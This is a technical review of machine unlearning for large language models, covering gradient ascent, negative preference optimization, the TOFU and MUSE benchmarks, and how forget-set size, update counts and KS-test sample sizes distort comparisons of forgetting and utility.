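# Forget-Set Size and Successive Deletion Requests in Benchmarks of Machine Unlearning

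## Removal requests, forget sets and the scoring of unlearning

Machine unlearning techniques alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Research began with simpler classifiers, a few of which allow exact deletion, and has since moved to large language models, where exact deletion is far harder. Developers train these models on text from across the web, some of which is private, copyrighted, or could help a person do harm. Removal requests usually name particular passages of text, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). A growing body of work deals with broader requests to remove everything a model holds about one person or thing.

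In April 2023, one person complained to Canada's federal privacy commissioner about OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. The complaint grew into a joint inquiry with three provinces, which published its findings on May 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI*. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the commissioners found, among other faults, that ChatGPT's users had no way to access, correct or delete the personal data used in training. OpenAI has since retired the offending models and now filters names and phone numbers out of its training data, but this filtering doesn't change models that have already been trained. For those models, OpenAI offers a portal where people can ask to have their data kept out of ChatGPT's answers. The portal works by suppressing output,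 writes a reputation consultant in the Society for Computers & Law's *When a Client Asks You to Correct What AI Says About Them*.

Copyright claims can be much larger. On July 20, 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and the owners of about 482,000 works that it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers past copying, and the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) stresses that the settlement releases no claims over what a model outputs. An owner who finds passages of a book in a chatbot's answers therefore still has grounds for complaint, and might reasonably want the book removed from the model.

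### Target model and retrained model

Write $D$ for the training data. A request picks out a forget set $D_f$, and whatever remains is the retain set, $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. Training on all of $D$ produces the target model, $M_0$. Training on $D_r$ alone produces the retrained model, which has never seen the forget set and so serves as the reference for perfect unlearning. An unlearning method $U$ starts from the target model and returns an unlearned one:

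$$M_u = U(M_0, D_f, D_r)$$

Many methods need only the forget set and leave $D_r$ out.

Retraining would settle the matter, and it is what exact unlearning amounts to. The trouble is the bill. Ten requests handled this way mean ten complete training runs, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, judge the cost impractical, above all where requests come often. Approximate unlearning gives up the guarantee. It adjusts the existing model cheaply and aims only for similar behaviour, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, write as a minimisation:

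$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} \, d(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, $p$ ranges over the distributions the method can reach, and $d$ is a measure of distance between them. A deployed system has no $p^*$ to compare with, because producing one would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

Benchmarks obtain a retrained model by repeating only a small part of the training. Researchers take a finished language model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a small body of new text, once with the forget set and once without. Lee and colleagues used BBC articles from after August 2023 and a model released before then, so the starting model could not have seen them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) went further and used 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers, so that no model could know them beforehand.

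Testing unlearning on freshly fine-tuned facts is convenient, but Ren and colleagues point out that these facts are separate from the rest of a model's knowledge and easier to handle than facts from the original training. Models also tend to forget fine-tuned facts during any further training, so part of what looks like unlearning may be ordinary forgetting.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimises

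$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

and so pushes the probability of the forget-set text down.

This loss has no built-in stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The loss is about −0.7 at a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and each further tenfold cut in the probability lowers it by another 2.3. The formula also does not include the retrained model, whose behaviour unlearning aims to match, so an optimiser can pass the point of closest resemblance to that model and keep going.

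Gradient ascent also keeps changing the model after an example has been forgotten. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show, for a simple classifier, that the gradient for an already forgotten example stays at a roughly constant size, so every step moves the model about as far as the last. They call the result catastrophic collapse, in which utility drops quickly to zero and the answers turn to gibberish. When they removed 1% of TOFU's authors, gradient ascent reached its best forgetting score at the sixth step, and the score declined sharply afterwards. One can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case without a discernible pattern, so the experimenter has to impose a stopping rule. Lee and colleagues, for instance, halted a run at the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which the model did worse than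 the retrained model on retain-set questions, or after ten epochs if that never happened.

### Adding a retain-set term

The usual remedy is a second loss, computed on the retain set, which pulls against the first:

$$L(\theta) = L_{GA}(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how hard it pulls. One choice for $L_r$ is ordinary gradient descent on retained text:

$$L_r(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

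The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$L_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_{ref}$ is the model before unlearning. Gradient descent trains the model towards the correct retained text. The KL term trains it towards whatever the earlier model would have answered, mistakes included. Either way the optimiser now has two goals that can point in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on the weight between them.

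### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues changed the forgetting loss itself. Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse half, with the forget-set text in that role. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$, the probability now divided by the probability before unlearning. The loss is

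$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. As $r$ goes to zero this loss goes to zero and no lower, so it has the floor that gradient ascent lacks.

The gradient shows the effect more plainly. It is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

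At the start, $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so NPO's first update is the same as gradient ascent's. With $\beta = 1$, once an example's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, its weight is about 0.02 and it barely moves the model. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in logistic regression with forget examples that overlap little, the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

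$\beta$ controls how soon NPO's gradient fades as the probability of the targeted text drops. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Lee and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, where a hundredfold drop in probability leaves the gradient's weight at about 0.77. The probability of a long passage can fall much further, so the weight does fade eventually. A fading gradient can also weaken removal. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared how strongly the gradient of each loss acts to remove the targeted data, and found a stronger effect with gradient ascent than with NPO.

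### Forgetting and utility

Every evaluation of unlearning needs at least two scores. The forgetting score measures how the model performs on the forget set, and the utility score measures what it can still do on data outside that set. Neither score is worth much alone. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to every question has, in a sense, forgotten perfectly, but it has no utility.

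In the news half of MUSE, scores on questions about the forget set and the retain set rise and fall together. MUSE scores each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct one.

| Model | Score on the forget set | Score on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent | 31.0 | 27.3 |
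| Gradient ascent with retain-set KL term | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain-set gradient descent | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO with retain-set KL term | 49.0 | 45.4 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on articles it has never read, presumably because guesses and common words earn some overlap. The target for unlearning is therefore 33.1 rather than zero. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own push the score below this target and leave a model that answers nothing correctly. Both must have lost all their utility within a single epoch, because the stopping rule would have ended the run at any earlier epoch with utility below the retrained model's 55.0. NPO's lower bound did not prevent this, possibly in part because $\beta$ was small.

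Adding a retain-set term makes the failures less severe. Gradient ascent combined with gradient descent on the retain set comes close to the retrained model on the forget set, but the model loses half its utility. With the KL term instead, the model keeps about four fifths of its utility but also much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. Every method in this table forgets too little, damages the model too much, or both.

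Forgetting can also go too far. A common way to test whether a text was in a model's training data is to measure the model's loss on it, which tends to be low for text the model has trained on. If unlearning drives that loss abnormally high, an outsider can take it as a sign that the text was deleted, and the removal request then fails to protect privacy.

Forgetting and utility scores both have limits. Ren and colleagues review experiments in which supposedly forgotten answers came back after adversarial prompts or light fine-tuning on other data, which suggests that gradient-ascent methods often hide knowledge rather than erase it. A good forgetting score is therefore evidence about how a model behaves on the prompts the evaluator tried. Each benchmark measures utility on its own small sample of what a model can do, and a developer's internal tests may give different results.

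### One request and many

So far there has been one forget set and one run. People do not send their requests together, though, and the law does not let a provider wait indefinitely for the next one. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes a method for this setting, assumes that a provider will collect requests for a while and process them in rounds. Each round then has its own forget set, and the rounds form a sequence $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_T$. Sequential unlearning is the recursion

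$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

in which $M_0$ is the target model and each later model starts from the one before it. The proper reference changes as well: after request $t$ it is a model trained on $D$ without any of $D_1, \dots, D_t$, so that a full comparison needs a new retrained model for every step.

Handling deletion requests in sequence adds demands that a single run cannot test. Unlearning for request $t$ may restore what request $t-1$ removed, or each request may reduce the model's utility a little further. According to *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), each new deletion has to preserve the earlier ones without access to the data they targeted, so the old forget sets cannot simply be unlearned again.

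The losses above give some reason to expect trouble with successive requests. If $\pi_{ref}$ is the model that each request starts from, every new forget set begins with $r = 1$ and NPO's weight returns to full strength. The fall in that weight slows the model's drift within one request but does not limit the total distance over many. The KL term has the same weakness, because it ties $M_t$ to $M_{t-1}$, including any damage $M_{t-1}$ already carries. Errors too small to matter in one round could add up over several, as *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues. Ren and colleagues give an illustration in which a 3% loss of utility per request compounds to about 45% over 20 requests. This assumes that each request removes the same fraction of utility, which needs to be measured.

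The alternative is joint unlearning, which takes all the forget sets at once from the target model:

$$M_{joint} = U(M_0, D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_T)$$

It removes the same data in a single run.

Scalability is how a score changes as the forget set grows while the number of requests stays at one. Sustainability is how a score changes as the number of successive requests grows. A simple experiment mixes the two, because four requests of equal size also remove four times as much data as one. If utility has dropped after the fourth request, the cause could be the repetition or the amount of data. Separating these causes requires comparing the result with joint unlearning, in which the same data is removed in a single request.

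## Forget-set size in TOFU

TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, has three forget sets of different sizes drawn from the same data. Researchers who proposed new methods in 2025 and 2026 still report scores on them.

### The data and the three splits

Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent the authors' biographies. In a trial run with a generic prompt, most of the 50 authors were born between 1970 and 1980, and the book titles often used words such as "tides" and "whispers". For the final version, the researchers first set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and took title words from a catalogue of real books. This produced 200 authors and 4,000 question-answer pairs. Five epochs of fine-tuning on all the pairs raise the word overlap between the correct answers and those of Meta's Llama-2-7B from 0.36 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. For Microsoft's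 smaller Phi-1.5, the overlap rises from 0.44 to 0.87.

Every author comes from the same template, so a larger forget set contains more of the same kind of material, and the splits can be compared to test the effect of size. The 1% split removes 2 authors (40 pairs), the 5% split 10 authors (200 pairs) and the 10% split 20 authors (400 pairs). The model has to forget everything about the removed authors, and each split has its own retrained model, fine-tuned on the remaining 99%, 95% or 90% of the data.

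TOFU also requires that a method's compute grow at most linearly with the number of examples to forget. A fixed number of passes over the forget set satisfies this rule. A method with a retain-set term cannot run through the whole retain set, so it draws one random retain example for each forget example. The limit is meant to ensure that the owner of a system the size of ChatGPT can delete one person's data with little compute. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that a linear limit may not be the best choice. The limit also affects comparisons between splits, as discussed below.

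### Truth ratio, model utility and forget quality

TOFU's central measure is the truth ratio, which compares how likely a model finds wrong answers with how likely it finds the right one. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ in the same form. For example, where the correct answer gives an author's genre as historical fiction, a wrong one gives it as romance. The truth ratio is

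$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. The paraphrase is there because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on. If a model gives the paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong answers an average of 0.1, the truth ratio is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about the author has less reason to prefer the right answer, so its ratio should be nearer 1.

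Model utility combines three measures on three sets of questions. The sets move away from the deleted material by degrees: the remaining invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world. On each set TOFU records the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap (ROUGE-L recall) between the model's answer and the correct one, and the truth ratio converted to $\max(0, 1 - R)$ so that higher is better. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers $s_1, \dots, s_9$:

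$$MU = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

A single low score lowers the harmonic mean sharply. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.31. A utility near zero therefore means that at least one measure is near zero, though the model may still do well on the others.

Forget quality asks whether the unlearned model looks like the retrained one. TOFU computes the truth ratio on forget-set questions for both models, which gives two collections of numbers. Let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios at or below $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes the largest gap between these curves,

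$$D = \sup_x \left| F_U(x) - F_R(x) \right|$$

and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from one distribution. That p-value is the forget quality. Researchers usually treat anything above 0.05 as a pass.

Maini and colleagues preferred the truth ratio to raw probability because two models retrained with different random seeds may give different probabilities for the same answer. They preferred the KS test to tests of means or medians because they wanted to compare whole distributions. Their approach also takes little compute because it needs only one retrained model, whereas a 2023 unlearning competition asked for more than 500 copies. However, they treat a high p-value as evidence that no difference exists, when it normally means only that the test found none.

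### The 2024 baselines at 1%, 5% and 10%

Maini and colleagues tested four methods on both models. Three used gradient ascent, either alone or with one of the two retain-set terms (gradient descent or KL). The fourth trained the model to reply "I don't know", in one of 100 phrasings, while also training it on retained answers. Every run lasted five epochs.

With a 1% forget set, utility hardly changed and forget quality improved, but not enough. Every p-value stayed below 0.001 for Phi-1.5, and none exceeded 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. Five more epochs of unlearning on Phi-1.5 did not bring any method above 0.05.

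With forget sets of 5% and 10%, unlearning damaged the models. At 5%, several models, including some unlearned with gradient ascent, reached high forget quality, but their utility had fallen so far that they were useless. Some began to produce gibberish after two epochs, even when the loss included a retain-set term. When asked about one author's literary plans, a damaged Llama-2-7B started a sentence and then repeated the word "running".

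When gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent removed 5% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, word overlap dropped sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors, and barely at all on world facts. Methods with access to the retain set sometimes lost utility quickly and then regained it while their forget quality decayed, so their scores depend partly on when the run stops.

The high forget quality at 5% is also suspect. A model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers the same tiny probability, which can put its truth ratios close to those of the retrained model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the utility score to expose such models. (Gibberish is no guaranteed pass, since in their own checks a model with random weights failed the test on every split.)

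### From 10% to 90%

Zhang and colleagues repeated the three splits with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using five random seeds and ten epochs instead of five, and plotted each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. In this setup, some of the older methods did pass 0.05 on the 1% split. On the 5% split only variants of NPO passed, and on the 10% split only NPO with retain-set gradient descent both passed and kept most of the model's utility.

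They then rearranged the data to remove 20%, 30% and 50% of the authors. NPO with the retain-set term was the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50% its forget quality fell to about 0.001, still well ahead of the rest. Raising the weight on the retain-set term to 5 at 50% and 12 at 90% brought forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. On the 10% split, forget quality had improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2 but had worsened by the time it reached 5, so the best weight evidently grows with the forget set.

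This is the strongest evidence in TOFU that a large forget set does not have to ruin a model, but it has two limitations. First, choosing the weight by forget quality requires the retrained model, which nobody has in deployment. Second, removing 90% of TOFU is an unusual task because it leaves only 400 pairs, the same ones TOFU uses to score utility on the invented authors. If Zhang and colleagues kept to one retain example per forget example, each epoch drew 3,600 times from those 400 pairs, and each pair was used about 90 times over ten epochs. Such a run is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, which is how one makes the retrained model. A real deletion request leaves almost all of the data in place, so the 90% result is weak evidence of how unlearning would perform on one.

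### Methods from 2024 to 2026

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, froze the model's weights and trained small added matrices (low-rank adapters). With a 1% forget set, all their methods came close to the retrained model within one epoch. At 5% and 10%, gradient ascent quickly lost utility, with or without retain-set gradient descent. Their own bounded loss, which lowers the probability of each targeted token relative to the most likely alternative, kept utility nearly constant at all three sizes. In some of the 10% runs, a version with specially initialised adapters unlearned too much, and its forget quality peaked and then fell.

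Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, scoring 13 variants on every split. Their own method blurs the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier words, and trains the model to imitate the blurred version on the forget set. They replaced the p-value with a forgetting score from 0 to 100, the harmonic mean of five measures such as low word overlap with the correct answer. Their utility score also averages more measures than TOFU's, so neither column below can be compared with the 2024 figures.

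| Method | Utility at 1% | Utility at 5% | Utility at 10% | Forgetting at 1% | Forgetting at 5% | Forgetting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 29.3 | 50.3 | 69.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 64.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| Preference optimization | 75.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 77.2 | 74.3 |
| Entropy maximisation | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
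| Attention smoothing | 76.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 78.7 |

All five methods in the table include gradient descent on the retain set. Preference optimization trains the model to prefer "I don't know" over the forget-set text, and entropy maximisation trains it to be uncertain about the forget set.

Results on the 1% split are a poor guide to results on the larger splits. Preference optimization keeps practically all of its utility at 1%, but its utility is zero at 5% and 10%. Entropy maximization keeps its utility, but its forgetting score drops by more than a third between 5% and 10%. Gradient ascent has unexpectedly lower utility at 5% than at 10%, and its forgetting score collapses at both sizes, probably because its output is repetitive. One of the five measures in the forgetting score rewards varied text, and a near-zero value on any one measure brings their harmonic mean close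 to zero.

NPO loses about 8 points of utility as the forget set grows from 1% to 5%, and none from 5% to 10%. The utility of attention smoothing stays nearly flat across all three sizes, but Zare Zade and colleagues developed the method themselves and chose its main setting separately for each task.

*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on the 10% split and used newer models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the truth, a wrong alternative or the retrained model's answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent kept 88% of retained answers, rather than collapsing as it had in the 2024 results, but it forgot only 49% of what it should have. NPO kept 83% and forgot 75%. The results evidently depend a good deal on tuning and the choice of model, so a figure for damage at 10% means little unless both are reported.

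### Larger forget sets get more training

The obvious reading of these results is that deleting more data does more harm. But TOFU changes something else along with the size. With $N$ forget-set pairs, $E$ epochs and a batch of $B$ pairs per update, the number of updates to the model is

$$T = \frac{N E}{B}$$

Maini and colleagues used $E = 5$ and $B = 32$ for every forget-set size. The methods with a retain-set term also draw more retained examples as the forget set grows.

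| | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs to forget | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| Updates in five epochs | about 6 | about 31 | about 62 |
| Draws from the retain set | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pairs in the retain set | 3,960 | 3,800 | 3,600 |

A model on the 10% split thus gets ten times as many updates as one on the 1% split. This matters most for gradient ascent, whose steps do not shrink once an example is forgotten. Its collapse at 10% could come from the 400 pairs or from the 62 updates, and the design does not separate the two. The extra retain-set draws have the opposite effect, since they give the model more training on what it should keep. At 1%, a run uses at most about a twentieth of the retain set.

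The near-vertical paths at 1% are less impressive given that six updates, the first at a reduced learning rate, limit both the harm to the model and the amount of forgetting. Cha and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for Llama-2-7B and got close to the retrained model at 1% after one epoch, which is one or two updates. The comparison is loose because adapters respond differently to the learning rate than full weights do, but it suggests that the 2024 models were under-trained at 1%, rather than that the task was difficult. Doubling the epochs on Phi-1.5 didn't settle this, because it gave only about 12 updates, fewer than half the default number for the 5% split.

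Separating the effect of forget-set size from that of optimization takes two experiments, because $N$ cannot change while both the epochs $E$ and the updates $T$ stay fixed. One would hold the epochs constant, as TOFU does, so that the model trains on each pair equally often. The other would hold the updates constant, so that the model trains on each pair in a 1% set ten times as often as on each pair in a 10% set. If utility fell as the forget set grew in both experiments, the amount of data would be the likelier cause. If it fell only when the updates also increased, the extra training would be the cause. Neither the TOFU paper nor the NPO paper includes the second experiment. The difference in updates keeps growing beyond 10%. At the same batch size, ten epochs give about 12 updates at 1%, 125 at 10% and 1,125 at 90%.

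A developer facing a large deletion request can choose how many updates to run, and TOFU's linear rule sets only a maximum. If the damage comes mainly from the number of updates, stopping earlier might avoid much of it.

### The test gets stricter as the forget set grows

A separate problem is that the p-value depends on the size of the split, because a statistical test detects smaller differences when it has more data. The same gap between an unlearned and a retrained model therefore gives a lower forget quality on a larger split.

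Maini and colleagues give the large-sample condition under which the test rejects at significance level $\alpha$ with $n$ and $m$ observations:

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)}\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Both models answer the same questions, so $n = m = N$. Solving for the smallest $\alpha$ at which the test rejects gives the p-value

$$p \approx 2e^{-N D^2}$$

This is only the first term of a longer series. It is accurate when $p$ is small, but at $N = 40$ and $D = 0.125$ it gives 1.07, which is impossible for a probability. The full large-sample formula is

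$$p = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} e^{-k^2 N D^2}$$

If the largest gap between the two curves is 0.125 in every case, the unlearned models are equally far from their retrained counterparts, and the test result depends on the size of the forget set.

| Questions scored | p-value at a gap of 0.125 | Largest gap that still passes 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.91 | about 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.09 | about 0.14 |
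| 300 | 0.02 | about 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.004 | about 0.10 |

The same degree of forgetting that looks almost perfect at 1% clearly fails at 10%. The table includes a row for 300 questions because Zhang and colleagues score at most 300 pairs from any set, a limit they attribute to TOFU's own procedure. With that limit, the 10% test would be slightly more lenient than with all 400 pairs.

In a check published with TOFU, Maini and colleagues compared each retrained model with the original Llama-2-7B, which had never trained on any of the invented authors and so had nothing to forget. Its forget quality was 0.165 for the 1% forget set, 0.030 for 5% and 0.003 for 10%. Solving the formula for the gap, with 40, 200 and 300 questions, gives about 0.25, 0.145 and 0.147. The gap is almost the same at 5% and 10%, but the p-value is ten times smaller at 10%.

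The same comparison suggests that forget quality is too sensitive at the larger splits. A model with no knowledge of the authors fails the test at 5% and 10%, presumably because it also was not trained on TOFU's style of question and answer, as the retrained model was. The test responds to any difference in the truth ratios, even one unrelated to the deleted facts. It does give high p-values when models are similar. When Maini and colleagues compared retrained models from different splits on authors that neither had seen, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

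A result from Rezaei and colleagues shows how far the p-value can exaggerate a difference. Their method estimates the effect of the forget set by training an earlier saved copy of the model on it, then subtracts that effect from the final model. They ran the 10% task on a small Llama model that had been trained on TOFU and then on ordinary web text. With a copy saved before the TOFU training, the judge rated 83% of the forget set as forgotten, and forget quality was 0.70. With a copy saved after it, the judge rated 73% as forgotten, and forget quality was about one in a billion. Word overlap and utility were nearly the same in both cases. Both measures were higher with the first copy, but the judge's ratings differed by ten percentage points and forget quality by more than eight orders of magnitude.

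The 2024 failures at 1% are more informative because the test is lenient there. With 40 questions, a p-value below 0.01 requires a gap of more than about 0.36. Before unlearning, the target model's gap was about 0.45, judging by its published p-value of 0.0005. The baselines on Llama-2-7B had therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap to the retrained model, and they would have failed a stricter test by a wider margin. This again suggests too few updates.

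### Which comparisons between splits hold up

Forget quality can be used to rank methods within one split, because all of them are tested on the same questions and compared with the same retrained model. Small differences between high p-values are best ignored.

A lower p-value on one split than on another does not show that forgetting was worse. Comparing the gap $D$ directly is better but still imperfect, because chance alone produces larger gaps in smaller samples. Two sets of truth ratios from the same distribution would differ by about 0.19 on average with 40 questions and by about 0.06 with 400. A simple fix is to draw 40 questions at random from each split, run the test, and repeat the draw many times. This makes the test equally strict across splits, but weak at detecting differences on all of them.

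The NPO results for forget sets of 10% and larger avoid this problem by accident. Zhang and colleagues wanted to reuse the wrong answers that GPT-4 had already written, so they scored forgetting on the standard 10% questions even when they removed more. Their p-values from 10% to 90% are therefore based on the same number of questions and are comparable in that respect. However, at 90% the score covers only one in nine of the deleted authors.

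Utility can be compared across splits more reliably than forget quality can. The questions about real authors and world facts are the same for every split, and no p-value is involved, so a fall in utility from the 1% split to the 10% split is a real loss. The cause of that loss is unclear if the number of updates also grows with the size of the forget set. The forgetting score of Zare Zade and colleagues also avoids the sample-size problem, but it does not compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. It rewards distance from the correct answer, so a model can score well by being wrong in ways that the retrained model never would be.

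These limits also apply when researchers use the TOFU splits as a sequence of requests. TOFU's largest standard forget set contains only 400 short answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how forget-set size affects the unlearning of longer texts, which other benchmarks measure in tokens rather than authors.

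## Forget-set size in MUSE and other benchmarks

A publisher's removal request would cover whole articles or books, which contain far more text than TOFU's short answers. Lee and colleagues built MUSE to test unlearning at that scale. Two of its six criteria are scalability and sustainability, and the other four can be measured in a single unlearning run.

### The six criteria

Three of MUSE's criteria reflect what the data owner wants. First, the model should not reproduce the text, so the evaluators give it the opening of a passage and measure the word overlap between its continuation and the real one. Second, the model should not know the content. To test this, GPT-4 wrote questions from 2,048-token excerpts, and Lee and colleagues kept only those whose answers appeared word for word in the excerpt. Third, an outsider should not be able to tell that the text was in the training data.

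For this last criterion MUSE uses a loss-based membership test, which compares forget-set text with similar text the model never trained on. The area under the test's ROC curve (AUC) measures how well it separates them, and a value of 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Privacy leakage is the distance from the retrained model's value:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{AUC_{u} - AUC_{r}}{AUC_{r}}$$

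Here $u$ stands for the unlearned model and $r$ for the retrained one. On news, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. The target model's AUC is close to zero because it still assigns high probability to forget-set text, so its leakage is −99.8%. Gradient ascent with retain-set gradient descent overshoots to +108.1%, an AUC of about 0.98. Gradient ascent alone brings leakage closest to zero, at 5.2%, but leaves the model with no utility.

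The other three criteria, utility, scalability and sustainability, reflect the interests of the company that runs the model. Utility is the question-answering score on the retain set. Lee and colleagues judge scalability and sustainability by the trend in another score, such as utility.

### The two corpora and their sizes

For the news corpus, Lee and colleagues split BBC articles at random into a forget set, a retain set and a held-out set for the membership test, so the forgotten and retained articles are the same kind of text. For the books corpus, the forget set comes from the Harry Potter novels and the retain set from a fan wiki about them, so a method has to remove the books while keeping facts about spells and characters that the wiki also covers. A separate retain set is used for the retain-set loss, so that methods don't train on the text used to score their utility.

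The MUSE paper gives inconsistent forget-set sizes across four tables. Three list the news forget set at 0.8 million tokens, and one lists it at 3.3 million. Three list the books forget set at 1.1 million, and one, which compares MUSE with TOFU, lists it at 3.3 million. The 3.3 million figure is most likely the size of the enlarged news set from the scalability test, entered under books by mistake. The claim that MUSE is 22 times larger than TOFU depends on this figure, since 3.3 million divided by TOFU's 0.15 million is 22. Using the sizes in the other tables, the standard news set is about five times TOFU's size and the books set about seven times.

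The comparison also understates how much larger MUSE's forget sets are than TOFU's. The 0.15 million tokens must cover all of TOFU, whose 4,000 question-answer pairs would then average about 37 tokens each. If they covered only the 10% forget set, each pair would average 375 tokens, far too long for TOFU's answers. TOFU's 10% forget set therefore has roughly 15,000 tokens, and even MUSE's standard news set is more than 50 times as large.

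### The scalability test

To test scalability, Lee and colleagues collected more BBC articles and ran gradient ascent, NPO and variants of both with retain-set terms on four forget sets of 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. Utility fell as the forget set grew.

MUSE reports only utility for its scalability test, so the result does not show whether the methods forgot the larger sets properly, forgot too little, or forgot far too much. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own had already lost all utility in MUSE's main results, at 0.8 million tokens. If the scalability test used the same settings, only the four variants with a retain-set term had any utility left to lose, so the result is informative only about those four.

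Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, reran the test and added a score on the original forget set. Their method leaves the large model's weights unchanged. They fine-tune one small model on the text to forget and another on text to keep, then shift the large model's score for each possible next token by the difference between the small models' scores. A larger forget set requires more training only for the small models, but running them alongside the large model adds computation for every word generated, over a third more with two models of 1.3 billion parameters and one of 7 billion. Merchant and Levy report strong results at all sizes, but they were testing their own method. If those results hold up, they suggest that the decline in MUSE comes from how the older methods change the weights, and is not an unavoidable result of removing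 more text.

### A stopping rule that checks once per epoch

To decide when to stop unlearning, MUSE compares the unlearned model's utility with the retrained model's after each epoch, up to a limit of ten. This threshold is very strict on news, where the target model starts at 55.2 and the retrained model scores 55.0. A drop of 0.2 points is enough to end a run, even though the 95% confidence interval for the target model's score is 50.7 to 59.9.

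The published stopping points are hard to reconcile with the rule. On news, NPO with either retain-set term and gradient ascent with the KL term all ran to the tenth epoch and ended with utility between 40.5 and 45.4. Under the rule as written, all three must have stayed at or above 55.0 for nine epochs and then lost 10 to 15 points in the tenth. On books, the target model scores 66.9 and the retrained model 74.5, so the stopping condition is met before unlearning begins, and every run should stop after one epoch unless utility rises. Yet gradient ascent with the KL term ran for five epochs and NPO with the KL term for four. Lee and colleagues probably allowed some tolerance that they do not describe.

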